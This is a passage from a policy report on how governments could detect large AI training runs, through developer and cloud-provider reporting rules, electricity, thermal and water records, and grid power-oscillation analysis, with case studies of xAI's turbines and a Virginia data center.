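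The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. On July 30, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress. If it passes, officials will still have to wait for the bureau to write rules under it. IAPS, a think tank that supports the idea, criticizes the Senate version in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

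### Reports from developers

Governments can also ask developers directly. Executive Order 14110 did this for American companies, in a section separate from the one on foreign cloud customers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to describe planned or ongoing training, how they protected the model, and the results of safety tests. Companies with computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

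That cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit, where the chip is twice as fast. A cluster that size was enormous in 2023, but by late 2026 a single building at Abilene exceeded the threshold at either precision.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put these duties on a regular schedule. American companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster above the threshold, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send each company questions about its work. It expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later, and no comparable federal duty to report training runs appears to have replaced it.

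The European Union does impose such a duty. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission if training the model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the law presumes that a model could pose systemic risks. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

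The EU threshold is ten times lower than the American one and stays useful for longer. The American threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, while the EU threshold would still cover any that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU also adds up all the computation that goes into a model. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The American proposal referred to individual runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer might have argued that neither stage qualified.

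The Commission learns about a model from its developer, though, and nobody else has to confirm the developer's figure. The duty to notify also applies only to developers that place models on the EU market, so a company that trained a model purely for its own use outside Europe would have no reason to notify anyone.

### The case for cloud providers as intermediaries

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for wider cloud reporting in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banking rules, which require banks to verify their clients and report suspicious transactions. Their scheme would apply above a threshold of computing use, which the government would adjust over time to cover frontier developers and few others.

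They argue in part that a cloud service is easier to control than a chip. The seller has little say over a chip's use after it is exported, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time. Heim and colleagues later added that providers could keep records for the government, verify what customers say about their work and enforce the rules.

The main benefit of cloud customer records for regulators is a second source to check against developers' own reports. If a developer reports no large run but its cloud provider reports renting it 100,000 chips on a single network, the regulator has a reason to investigate. However, the provider may not be fully independent. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so both would lose money if a regulator stopped their customer's run.

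Companies raised several objections in the Commerce Department's 2021 consultation, before the plan included training reports. Some worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. The department replied that the law either did not protect the information it wanted or allowed exceptions. A better answer is that officials can learn a lot from chip counts and rental periods without seeing any of the customer's data. These figures are still commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use them to guess when a new model was coming. The government would have to keep them as confidential as export licence applications.

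Many respondents also expected high costs, a reasonable complaint about a rule that made providers check every account, including those of people renting one small server. Egan and Heim's threshold would avoid most of that work because it would affect only customers who already negotiate contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. This argument weakens as the threshold falls to keep up with more efficient training.

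Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Egan and Heim propose coordinating with other countries to address this. The November 2026 rule is more forceful and makes customer checks a condition of getting American chips, wherever the data center is. This works as long as foreign providers depend on those chips, so it doesn't affect a Chinese developer that rents Huawei processors in Inner Mongolia.

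Some respondents doubted that identity checks would stop sophisticated hackers, and they were probably right about hackers who need only a few servers for a week. Hiding a frontier training run is harder, but a developer could rent through several shell companies or split its order among providers. If it rented 8,000 chips from each of two clouds, each provider would see only half of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example. An official who received both providers' reports could add the figures together if the reports listed the same beneficial owner. The developer would also have to train efficiently across two separate networks or use each cloud for a different stage of the work.

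The most serious problem with cloud customer records is that many developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centers and don't appear as customers when they use them. The five largest hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing capacity and use much of it themselves, though they rent some out. Governments could require owners of large clusters to report too, as Executive Order 14110 did, but officials would then have to rely on the developer's own account, with no separate cloud provider's records to compare it with.

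### Whether a report would arrive in time

In the table, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. "Late" means that the developer or provider knew nothing in advance and used all the time the rule allowed.

| Rule | Deadline | Early report | Late report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 know-your-customer proposal, direct customer | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider learns of it | Before the run | Day 15, if the provider recognizes the run at once |
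| Same proposal, customer of a foreign reseller | 30 days | Before the run | Day 30, just after the run |
| Proposed US quarterly reports | 15 days after the quarter ends | Up to six months before the run | About 11 weeks after the run |
| EU notification | Two weeks after the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the developer knows it will | Before the run | About day 17 |
| November 2026 export rule | Licence before the chips are supplied or the service starts | Before the run | After the run, if the landlord misses a change of use |

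A frontier run takes months of planning, so the early dates are realistic for an honest developer. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to estimate total compute before a large pretraining run begins, so they have little excuse for a late notice. The late dates matter when someone is evading the rules or the hardware is very fast. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, so every late report in the table would come after the run had finished.

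Cloud records are most likely to give advance warning when a customer rents a large cluster for the first time. The provider has to reserve the chips and arrange the network before training can start, and the contract already lists the cluster's size, the rental dates and a customer name. If the government received a copy at signing, officials could have weeks or months of notice.

Long leases largely remove that advantage. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX runs to May 2029, so Anthropic could start and finish many training runs before then without signing a new contract. More frequent billing data would not help much, because a busy cluster uses the same number of chip-hours every week whatever it is doing. To detect a particular run, the provider would also have to monitor network traffic or power use, and the government would have to require the provider to report what it found.

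## Checking whether a site is running from electricity, heat and water

A site can have chips, power and a paying tenant while its computers sit idle. Working computers draw electricity and give off heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. An official can therefore look for activity in electricity meter readings, thermal images and water records. The meter readings are by far the best of these sources, if the official can get them.

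### From a meter reading to activity

Suppose a data center has 100 MW of IT power when all its chips are working, and the utility's meter records 64,800 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. The average draw is

$$\frac{64{,}800 \text{ MWh}}{720 \text{ h}} = 90 \text{ MW}.$$

Some of that went to cooling and other overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, the computers drew 75 MW, or 75% of their maximum. This ratio of average to maximum power is called the load factor. The official needs the average PUE for that month, not the peak PUE used for sizing a site, because cooling takes less power in mild weather. At a PUE of 1.1, the same reading would mean the computers drew 82 MW.

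Servers also draw power when they are switched on with nothing to do. If *L* is the load factor and *i* is the fraction of full power that idle servers draw, the share of full activity is roughly

$$a = \frac{L - i}{1 - i}.$$

A site with a load factor of 75% is about 67% active if idle servers draw 25% of full power, but 58% active if they draw 40%. An outsider rarely knows the idle draw, which depends on the hardware and on how many unused servers the operator switches off.

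The capacity estimate can cause a larger error. Epoch AI expects most of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the site's real IT power were 140 MW, a draw of 75 MW would mean a load factor of 54%. If the real figure were 71 MW, the computers would have drawn more than their maximum, which is impossible, so a meter reading can show that a capacity estimate is too low.

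The activity figure also differs from the utilization *u* in the formula for training computation. A chip waiting for data can still draw much of its full power, so a cluster running at 40% of its peak speed may look almost fully loaded on the meter. If the official entered 75% in the formula, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 1.9 for a run at 40% utilization, and by a factor of almost 7 at the 11% that Mirae attributed to xAI.

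Meter readings are most useful for ruling sites out. Suppose the computers at the same site averaged only 30 MW. If they draw 25 MW when idle, the site was about 7% active. At Abilene's ratio of 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is about 8,300 busy H100s, which could perform 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at 40% utilization. The official could safely rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would still be possible, because the idle draw might be 20 MW, in which case the computers could have performed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

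### What a steady load can mean

A large training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, apart from pauses when equipment fails. The resulting steady power use is a good way to tell a data center from an office block, but it doesn't reliably show whether the chips are being used for training or something else.

People use chatbots more during the day, so a site that serves one region may draw less power at night. But idle chips are expensive, and the operator can use them at night to serve customers on other continents or to do work that can wait until then. Experiments can also keep power use steady, and a hundred small ones running side by side could produce the same meter readings as one large run.

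A regular dip at night is therefore fairly good evidence that a site serves customers, but the absence of a dip is only weak evidence of training. A load that jumps to a high level, stays there for five weeks and then drops fits a training run better, though it would also fit a short rental or a long test of new equipment. To tell these cases apart, the official would need power measurements frequent enough to show the iteration cadence, which an ordinary meter averages out.

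Meters for large customers typically record consumption every 15 minutes to an hour, and utilities can often read them remotely. A cooperating utility could tell an official within days that a site had become busy. A monthly bill would arrive weeks later and show only an average. If a site ran at full power for ten days and at half power for twenty, the bill would be the same as if it had run at two thirds power all month.

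Behind-the-meter power requires a second set of readings. If an on-site gas plant burns fuel at a rate of 250 MW and converts 40% of the energy to electricity, it supplies 100 MW. At 30% efficiency, it would supply 75 MW. The official has to add this on-site power to the grid supply before calculating the load factor.

### What governments collect

The US government does not yet collect electricity-use data from every large data center. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, proposed an annual survey to collect it. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), citing the official notice, reports that the survey would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power and that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year.

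The European Union already has compulsory reporting. Devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* puts the United States about two years behind. The EU rules adopted in 2024 have a lower threshold and a more specific list of questions:

| | Proposed US survey (Form EIA-872) | EU rules adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | IT design capacity of 1 MW or more | Installed IT power of 500 kW or more |
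| Content | Energy consumption, plus physical and operating characteristics related to energy | Total energy, energy used by the computers, installed IT power, water use, reused heat and other items |
| Frequency | Once a year | Once a year |
| Delay | Filed in the year after the one it covers | Due by May 15 of the following year |
| Publication | Totals only | Totals only |
| Status | Open for comment until January 26, 2027; first survey planned for 2027 | In force |

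The EU form is better for measuring activity because it lists the computers' electricity use separately, so the official wouldn't have to guess the PUE. Computers with 100 MW of installed power could use at most 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so if they used 438, their load factor would be 50%.

The American notice contains no list of questions and does not specify whether companies would have to answer, though the agency probably wants them to. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) described its voluntary pilot surveys as a step towards a mandatory one. The pilots asked about annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, PUE and servers, but each company received only some of the questions. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies to approach in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. In an earlier letter, Warren's office pointed out that a 1974 law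 already lets the agency demand data from facilities that use a lot of energy.

Even a mandatory survey would be of little use for finding a training run. The EIA would collect the answers under a confidentiality law that allows identifiable responses to be used only for statistical purposes, so an official investigating a company could not just ask for its form. The answers would also arrive too late, because the 2027 survey would cover 2026, and a run that started in January 2026 would not appear for at least a year. The run would not stand out in an annual figure either, since a site with a load factor of 90% for one month and 30% for the other eleven would average 35%.

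The Data Center Oversight Act, a bill that Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in late October, would require the EIA to publish information about existing and proposed data centers (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Operators would have to disclose who owns the data centers and how much energy and water they use. Companies that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill would give an official more information than the proposed survey if the EIA published figures for each site.

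Utilities may also have to report data centers' electricity use, which would give the official a source independent of the operators. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that adds computing sites to Form 861, an annual form that utilities already use to report their electricity sales.

None of these measures would add much evidence of what a site is used for. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group ARI calls for mandatory reporting that separates training from inference. That breakdown would be valuable if the operator reported it honestly, but an official who doubted it could not check it against the electricity bill.

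In the meantime, national totals come from models. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for 2023, about 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4% of American electricity use. The laboratory still works from shipments of computing equipment rather than meter readings. According to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), it multiplies the shipments by the modelled annual electricity use of each device and simulates the cooling.

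Smith and colleagues' main projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours. It rose 20%, to 782, when they assumed higher idle power and utilization for AI servers. Changing the number of chips shipped or how long the chips last had a smaller effect. So even experts with good shipment data are unsure how heavily AI servers are used, which is what an official wants to know about a single site.

A single training run is also far too small to show up in the national total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 130 MW for 29 days uses about 0.09 terawatt-hours, or 0.05% of the 2023 total.

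### Looking for heat

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so a running data center should be easy to detect. A building that covers five hectares and gives off 100 MW emits 2,000 watts per square metre, about twice the strength of direct midday sunlight.

Fans blow most of this heat into the air, so it doesn't warm the roof. Air is nearly transparent to a thermal camera, which mainly picks up the surfaces of the cooling equipment. Dry coolers get noticeably warm when the computers are busy. Evaporative towers stay closer to the temperature of the surrounding air because much of the heat leaves as water vapour. Two equally busy sites can therefore look quite different, so an official would do better to compare a site with earlier images of the same site.

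Public satellites are poorly suited to measuring a site's heat. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9, which the US government operates, record heat in pixels 100 metres across, so a large building may fill only a handful of them. Each satellite returns every 16 days, so together they provide one image every eight days if there are no clouds. They pass in mid-morning, when sunlight is already warming roofs and car parks; night images would avoid this problem. SatVu, a British company, took thermal images with a resolution of about 3.5 metres from its first satellite in 2023, enough to separate rows of cooling equipment, but the camera failed after about six months.

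Aircraft and drones get much closer and can distinguish individual machines. Their best-documented use at an AI data center was to check gas turbines. A turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings, so a running turbine is much easier to detect than a running server.

### The turbines in Memphis

When xAI built Colossus 1, it installed gas turbines to supply power that the grid could not yet deliver. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), gives a timeline of what followed. SELC's lawyers represent the NAACP, a civil rights organization, in a lawsuit against xAI, so it is not a neutral source.

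Residents noticed the turbines in summer 2024. In August, SELC asked the county health department for any permits, and the department found none. xAI applied in January 2025 for permission to run 15 turbines. Aerial photographs taken on April 9 showed 35. Days later, the city's mayor said that only 15 of them were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, so SELC sent up another flight with a thermal camera. The thermal images from April 24 showed more than 30 turbines running.

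The Federation of American Scientists describes the 15 turbines as permitted at the time. SELC says the county did not approve the permit until July 2, which would mean xAI had no air permit for any of the 35 turbines in April. The company began removing turbines after the NAACP threatened to sue in June. Thermal images from July 1 still showed 24 on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.

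An official who relied on the mayor's figure would have missed about half of the running turbines. The thermal images corrected this within about two weeks of the first photographs, without anyone needing access to the site. The images didn't show how much power each turbine was producing, so the official could only have estimated an upper limit. They also couldn't show whether the computers were training Grok or answering customers, because the exhausts would have been equally hot either way.

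The nonprofit newsroom Floodlight repeated the test at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies Colossus 2. *'A different set of rules'* reports that Floodlight's drone images from late January 2026 showed 15 of 27 unpermitted turbines running. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of them since November. The counts differ because the images cover one moment and the records cover several weeks. Mississippi's environment agency didn't dispute that turbines were operating, but argued that portable units were temporarily exempt from permits.

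This is a stronger test of the method than the Memphis case, because Floodlight could compare the images with official records and a reply from the regulator. It also shows how slow the work can be. In *Inside the reporting*, Gillies interviews the reporter, Evan Simon, who spent months getting a drone licence and practising. A winter storm then kept the rented drone in a hotel storeroom for nearly a week. Simon also asked three experts to check the images before he published the count. A government with its own aircraft could move faster, but it would still need suitable weather.

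Residents needed no equipment to notice the turbines. SELC records that neighbours in Southaven began complaining about turbine noise in November 2025, and Floodlight's records show turbines in use from that month. Air pollution was a much weaker signal. SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% increase in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis. An official would have to rule out traffic and weather before attributing such a small change to the site.

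### What water use can show

Evaporating one litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A site that gives off 100 MW produces 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so to remove all of it by evaporation would take

$$\frac{100{,}000 \text{ kW} \times 24 \text{ h}}{0.67 \text{ kWh per litre}} \approx 3.6 \text{ million litres a day.}$$

A site that cools entirely by evaporation will be billed for more water than it evaporates. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain and replace some of it. If the operator drains a quarter of the incoming water, the site needs 4.8 million litres to evaporate 3.6 million.

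An official can also work back from water use to power. The Memphis utility forecast that Colossus 1 would use up to a million gallons (3.8 million litres) of water a day. Evaporating all of it would remove about 106 MW of heat. This is about 70% of the 150 MW of power in the same forecast, so the two figures are roughly compatible.

However, many sites evaporate much less. The Congressional Research Service cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW data center in the United States uses about 725,000 litres a day on site, averaged across different types of cooling, which is a fifth of the full-evaporation figure. A water bill showing 725,000 litres a day could therefore come from a typical 100 MW site or from a 20 MW site that relies entirely on evaporation.

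Water records may be almost useless at sites with dry cooling or closed loops. Microsoft's Fairwater building has 369 MW of IT power and would need at least 13 million litres of water a day if it relied on evaporation. Dry cooling covers over 90% of the facility, so it would need 1.3 million litres a day if evaporation handled the remaining tenth. The closed loops at most American Stargate sites would use even less, whether the chips were busy or idle.

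Weather can change water use without any change in computing. Some operators evaporate water only on hot days, so their consumption can jump in July while the computers do the same work as in May. Cooling towers use less water in cold weather because they release more of the heat by warming the air and less by evaporation. The official should compare water use with that of earlier periods with similar weather before treating an increase as evidence of activity.

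Water utilities often bill monthly, which causes the same averaging problem as monthly electricity bills, and a few hot days can hide a change in activity, which makes the problem worse for water. Some sites also draw from their own wells or use recycled water, which may not appear on the utility's bill. Water records are most useful when the official already knows that a site has evaporative towers, especially if its consumption rises sharply in a cool month. Even then, the electricity meter would show the same change sooner and with less error.

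## Recognizing training from power swings on the grid

Training can make a data center's power use rise and fall every second or two. Billing meters average out these swings, but many transmission companies have faster instruments on the same lines, and the swings from a large run can be big enough for them to record. The Virginia utility Dominion Energy found such swings while investigating what looked like a problem with its grid.

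### Why training makes power rise and fall

A chip draws close to full power while it calculates its part of a training step and much less while it exchanges results with other chips, so the site's power draw rises and falls with each step. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% almost instantly when it stops to communicate. The paper estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a swing of 28 MW.

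The swing is this large only because the chips change power at the same time. In this example, each chip alternates between 700 and 140 watts. If the chips switched at random moments and spent half their time at each level, the ups and downs would nearly cancel, and the total would typically differ from its average by only about 0.06 MW. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that the chips' power doesn't average out like this in training, because all the chips have to wait at the same synchronization point.

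The frequency of the power swings varies from run to run. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, put it between 0.05 and 1 hertz (Hz), or from one cycle every 20 seconds to one every second. In one of their examples, power alternates between 50% and 100% of the rated load once a second.

### Finding a rhythm in a power record

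Analysts look for a rhythm by calculating the power record's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A cycle that repeats every 2.5 seconds produces a sharp peak at 0.4 Hz, while random changes spread over many frequencies. The peak stands out more clearly in a longer record. Ten minutes of data contain 240 of these cycles, enough to pick out a rhythm that would be hard to see in the raw record.

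Training power switches abruptly between high and low, so its spectrum also has peaks at multiples of the main frequency, called harmonics. Krajacic and colleagues give a formula for a load that switches between two levels. If the total swing is *S* and the load spends a share *D* of each cycle at the higher level, the height of peak number *h* is

$$A_h = \frac{2S}{h\pi}\,|\sin(h\pi D)|.$$

For a 28 MW swing with 70% of each cycle at high power, the first peak is 14.4 MW, the second 8.5 MW and the third 1.8 MW. Evenly spaced peaks suggest a single repeating process, but not necessarily a computer, because an industrial machine that switches on and off at regular intervals would produce a similar pattern.

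### Why inference usually has no steady rhythm

*On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) models each user request as a series of phases. These include decoding, when the chips use moderate power to generate the answer, and an idle phase, when they wait for the next request. Requests come at irregular times, so these phases don't line up across a data center.

Krajacic and colleagues note that operators may also run inference on smaller groups of synchronized servers than training, which makes the power swings smaller. The swings from many groups working independently would largely cancel out, like those from the randomly switching chips in the earlier example.

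There are probably exceptions in both directions. An operator could process stored requests in large batches that start together, which might create a rhythm without any training. A reinforcement learning run might look like inference while the model produces attempts and show a regular cycle only during updates. An official who sees no steady rhythm therefore can't rule out reinforcement learning.

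### Ko and Zhu's model

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a mathematical model of the swings to study their effect on the grid. Each training run in the model has a basic frequency $f_0$, and each cycle lasts

$$T = \frac{1}{f_0(1+\xi)}$$

seconds, where $\xi$ is a small random number that changes from cycle to cycle. With the spread that Ko and Zhu chose, about two thirds of the cycles in a 1 Hz run last between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The model has separate settings for training and fine-tuning:

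| Setting | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic frequency | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz | 0.3 to 0.7 Hz |
| Share of each cycle at high power | 55 to 80% | 70 to 90% |
| Average drop in power between phases | 30% | 80% |
| Share of the site's AI load | 90% in one large run, 5% in smaller runs | 5% |

Ko and Zhu simulated 1 GW data centers and treated 200 MW of each as fluctuating AI load. The largest run would account for 180 MW of that load, and a 30% drop in the run's power would lower the site's power by 54 MW.

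In 20 repeated simulations, the main oscillation on the grid stayed near 1 Hz despite the random variation. Ko and Zhu then cut the largest run's share of the AI load from 90% to 60% and filled the gap with smaller jobs. The 1 Hz peak shrank and became smaller than a peak near 1.8 Hz. An official would therefore find it easier to recognize a run that dominates a site than one that shares it with many other jobs.

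The 90% share is an educated guess, and Ko and Zhu had no measurements from a new frontier data center to compare with their results. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta reviewed the model and found its behavior consistent with their experience, which is helpful but weaker than a test against data. The 30% drop is smaller than the 80% that Jensen and colleagues report for an H100. For a run of a given size, the 80% figure gives a swing 2.7 times as large.

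The model leaves out inference because Ko and Zhu assumed inference runs at smaller, separate sites. Colossus 1 is a counterexample, since Anthropic planned to use the 300 MW site to serve Claude. An official therefore can't use the model to estimate how often a large inference site would look like training.

### The swings in Virginia

*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, describes an investigation into power swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line in July 2025. The line was in a part of Dominion's territory with many data centers. Another line had just gone out of service, so this one alone supplied the area, including a 100 MW data center. The swings repeatedly set off alarms for reaching 90% of the line's capacity. At first the outage seemed to have made the grid unstable, which was reasonable to suspect because Dominion had seen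 equipment controls behave abnormally in weakened parts of its grid before.

The team examined synchrophasor records from the surrounding substations. After the outage, the spectrum of the overloaded line had new peaks at 0.4 Hz and its multiples. To find the source, the team measured how strongly each line and load took part in the swings at the first three peaks. One of the data center's two supply connections stood out. The other showed no sign of these swings because the site had temporarily moved its load to the first.

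Power on a line feeding the area was swinging just as strongly, so the data center could have been causing the swings or responding to them. The team compared the changes in power with the changes in voltage and found that the swings came from the data center.

A 24-hour record then showed that the outage hadn't caused the swings. The rhythm was the same before and after the line failed at about 6:05 p.m. It had happened to pause just before the outage, so a shorter record made it look as though the outage had started the rhythm. The outage had only concentrated the swings on the one remaining line.

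The swings faded quickly with distance. At the next major substation, they split among several lines and transformers, and the team found no significant effect on the nearest 700 MW power plant. An official looking for a signal this size would need measurements taken near the data center.

Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of records, starting when the site was first connected in June 2024. Until early September, its power swung at 0.7 Hz, a rhythm that never returned. The 0.4 Hz rhythm appeared only after nearly a year. The most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds. Its frequency drifted in December 2024 but held steady in 2025, so the team wasn't sure that both periods had the same cause. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

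### The follow-up study

The first study described the site only as a data center. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues described it as an AI training load in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (November 2026). The power records alone couldn't establish this, so Dominion may know it from its customer.

The follow-up introduces a method that finds changes in the rhythm automatically. The software calculates spectra for one-minute windows of data that start 30 seconds apart. Each spectrum covers 900 frequencies, so the software condenses it into a few numbers that capture most of the variation. It then looks for the best places to divide the record, accepting a new division only if the two parts differ enough to justify it.

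The team tested the software on 1,000 simulated records, each with one sudden change, and it placed the change within about 30 seconds of the right time. In a three-hour record of the Virginia site from July 2025, it marked the start and end of each of five bursts of faster activity, between 1 and 7 Hz, and no false changes in the quiet periods.

The software needs the complete record before it can start, so it can't yet raise an alarm during a run. It also doesn't identify the cause of a change. The second data center the team tried it on was not used for AI training, but a faulty backup power system there had caused oscillations above 14 Hz for more than two hours. The software marked several changes there too, including some from a nearby arc furnace, which melts metal with electricity.

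### What the Virginia records leave open

The Virginia case shows that existing grid instruments can detect a training-like schedule from outside a data center, but the records do not identify the model, the customer or the size of the run.

A training run's size is hard to estimate from its power swings because a small run with deep power drops can cause the same swing as a large run with shallow ones. If power fell by 80% between phases, a 10 to 15 MW swing would mean the run drew 13 to 19 MW. With Ko and Zhu's figure of 30%, it would have drawn 33 to 50 MW. At the earlier figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, the run would use about 10,000 to 38,000 chips. Even the smallest such run could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, and the largest could do so in about eight days.

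A change of rhythm doesn't necessarily mean that a new run has started, either. Mishra and colleagues point out that AI clusters routinely change how they schedule and divide their work. A developer could change the rhythm in the middle of a run by giving each chip more data to process per step. Two similar runs in a row might also have the same rhythm.

The analysis was also retrospective, and an alarm had already drawn attention to the area. An official screening every large data center in a state would have no such clue. The team did not compare the site with a large inference site, so its results can't show how often this kind of screening would raise a false alarm.

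### Which instruments are fast enough

*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, assesses the available instruments. Grid control rooms normally rely on readings taken every one to five seconds, which is too slow to track these swings. The Virginia site's power cycled at 0.4 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds, so an instrument that took a reading every 2.5 seconds would measure the same point in each cycle and might show a steady load.

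Synchrophasors are fast enough to capture the main training rhythm, which Chatterjee and colleagues place between 0.1 and 1 Hz. The international standard guarantees their accuracy up to 2 Hz for one class of device and 5 Hz for the other. A commercial device the team tested measured a 5 Hz oscillation at full strength. When it took 60 readings a second of a 27 Hz oscillation, it missed between 72% and nearly all of the oscillation's strength, depending on its settings.

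Synchrophasors can also get the frequency of a fast oscillation wrong. In October 2024, one in Texas recorded 25 MW swings at about 7.5 Hz from a cryptocurrency mine. A faster recorder at the same place showed that the swings were 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The synchrophasor reported only 30 times a second, too slowly to follow the true cycle. An official who finds an unexpected oscillation above a few hertz should therefore check it with a faster instrument before explaining it.

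The faster recorders measure the electrical waveform itself, hundreds or thousands of times a second. They produce so much data that most companies save it only after a disturbance. In a Dominion trial, recorders at 66 substations generated 3.9 terabytes a day, which took hours to send to a central server. An official who only needs to find the main rhythm can instead use synchrophasors, which most transmission companies already have.

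An official would need these companies' cooperation or a legal order to get the records. With access to the right substation, software could take only minutes to look for a steady rhythm. Much of the delay would come from getting the data and finding someone to analyse it. Behind-the-meter power could hide some or all of the swing from the grid's instruments.

### Limits on power swings

Grid companies want data centers to reduce these swings. Rashwan and Meridji (2026) warn in *Large Load Performance Requirements* that the grid's frequency becomes harder to keep steady when many sites vary their load by up to 60% of their rated power every few seconds. Large grids also have natural frequencies at which power sways back and forth between regions, and a data center whose load swings at one of these frequencies can dangerously amplify the motion.

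Fuller (2026), in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, explains why his employer, the utility Southern Company, sets separate limits for slow and fast swings. Those between 0.1 and 5 Hz can disturb the wider grid, while those between 5 and 55 Hz can twist the shafts of generators. The limits are 10 MW in the slower band and 2.5 MW in the faster one, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. Other companies have set or proposed their own:

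| Company or grid operator | Limit on slow swings |
|---|---|
| Southern Company | 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz, checked in steps of 0.1 Hz |
| American Transmission Company | 25 MW for repeated changes within 5 seconds |
| ERCOT | 10 MW for repeated changes within 5 seconds |
| Long Island Power Authority | 10 MW in any narrow band between 1 and 5 Hz |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | 16 kilowatts in any 100 milliseconds |

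*Large Load Performance Requirements*, a list kept by the industry group ESIG, marks the rules of Southern Company, American Transmission Company and Alberta as final and ERCOT's as a draft.

Most of these limits would still leave a signal an official could find. If Southern Company measures a swing from its average level, a 15 MW square-shaped swing like the one in Virginia would produce a main peak of about 9.5 MW, just under the 10 MW limit. The 54 MW swing in Ko and Zhu's example would produce a peak of 34 MW, which the operator would have to reduce by more than two thirds. The remaining 10 MW would be about as strong as the signal Dominion detected.

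Alberta's limit is far stricter. Half of a 0.4 Hz cycle lasts 1.25 seconds, and in that time the site could change its power by only 0.2 MW. A swing that small would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the power use of other customers on the same line.

The rules may also give officials better data, because grid companies have to measure the swings to enforce their limits. The Long Island Power Authority's method requires at least 600 waveform readings a second, a much faster rate than that of typical synchrophasor data.

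### How power smoothing hides the rhythm

The simplest way to smooth a site's power draw is to keep the chips running during pauses in their work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that does this with meaningless calculations. It can make each chip draw nearly 800 watts, and it reduces its load when the real work needs the chip. In a test on a large training cluster, the software "completely mitigated" the training pulses and slowed the work by less than 3%, which would add less than a day to a 29-day run.

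Operators can turn the software on with a single setting, so they could easily use it to hide a training run from the grid's instruments. Honest operators also have a good reason to use it, since grid companies are asking for smoother power. An official therefore shouldn't treat a missing rhythm as evidence of either concealment or inference. The software's meaningless calculations also raise the site's electricity use, so an estimate of useful activity based on the meter would be too high.

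Batteries can smooth the power without wasting as much energy. In the design by Jensen and colleagues, a battery beside each rack of chips charges when the chips pause and discharges when they resume, so the power drawn from the grid changes gradually. They tested it on a 10-kilowatt prototype, which is much weaker evidence than a test on a full cluster. Larger batteries at the site's grid connection can also smooth the power.

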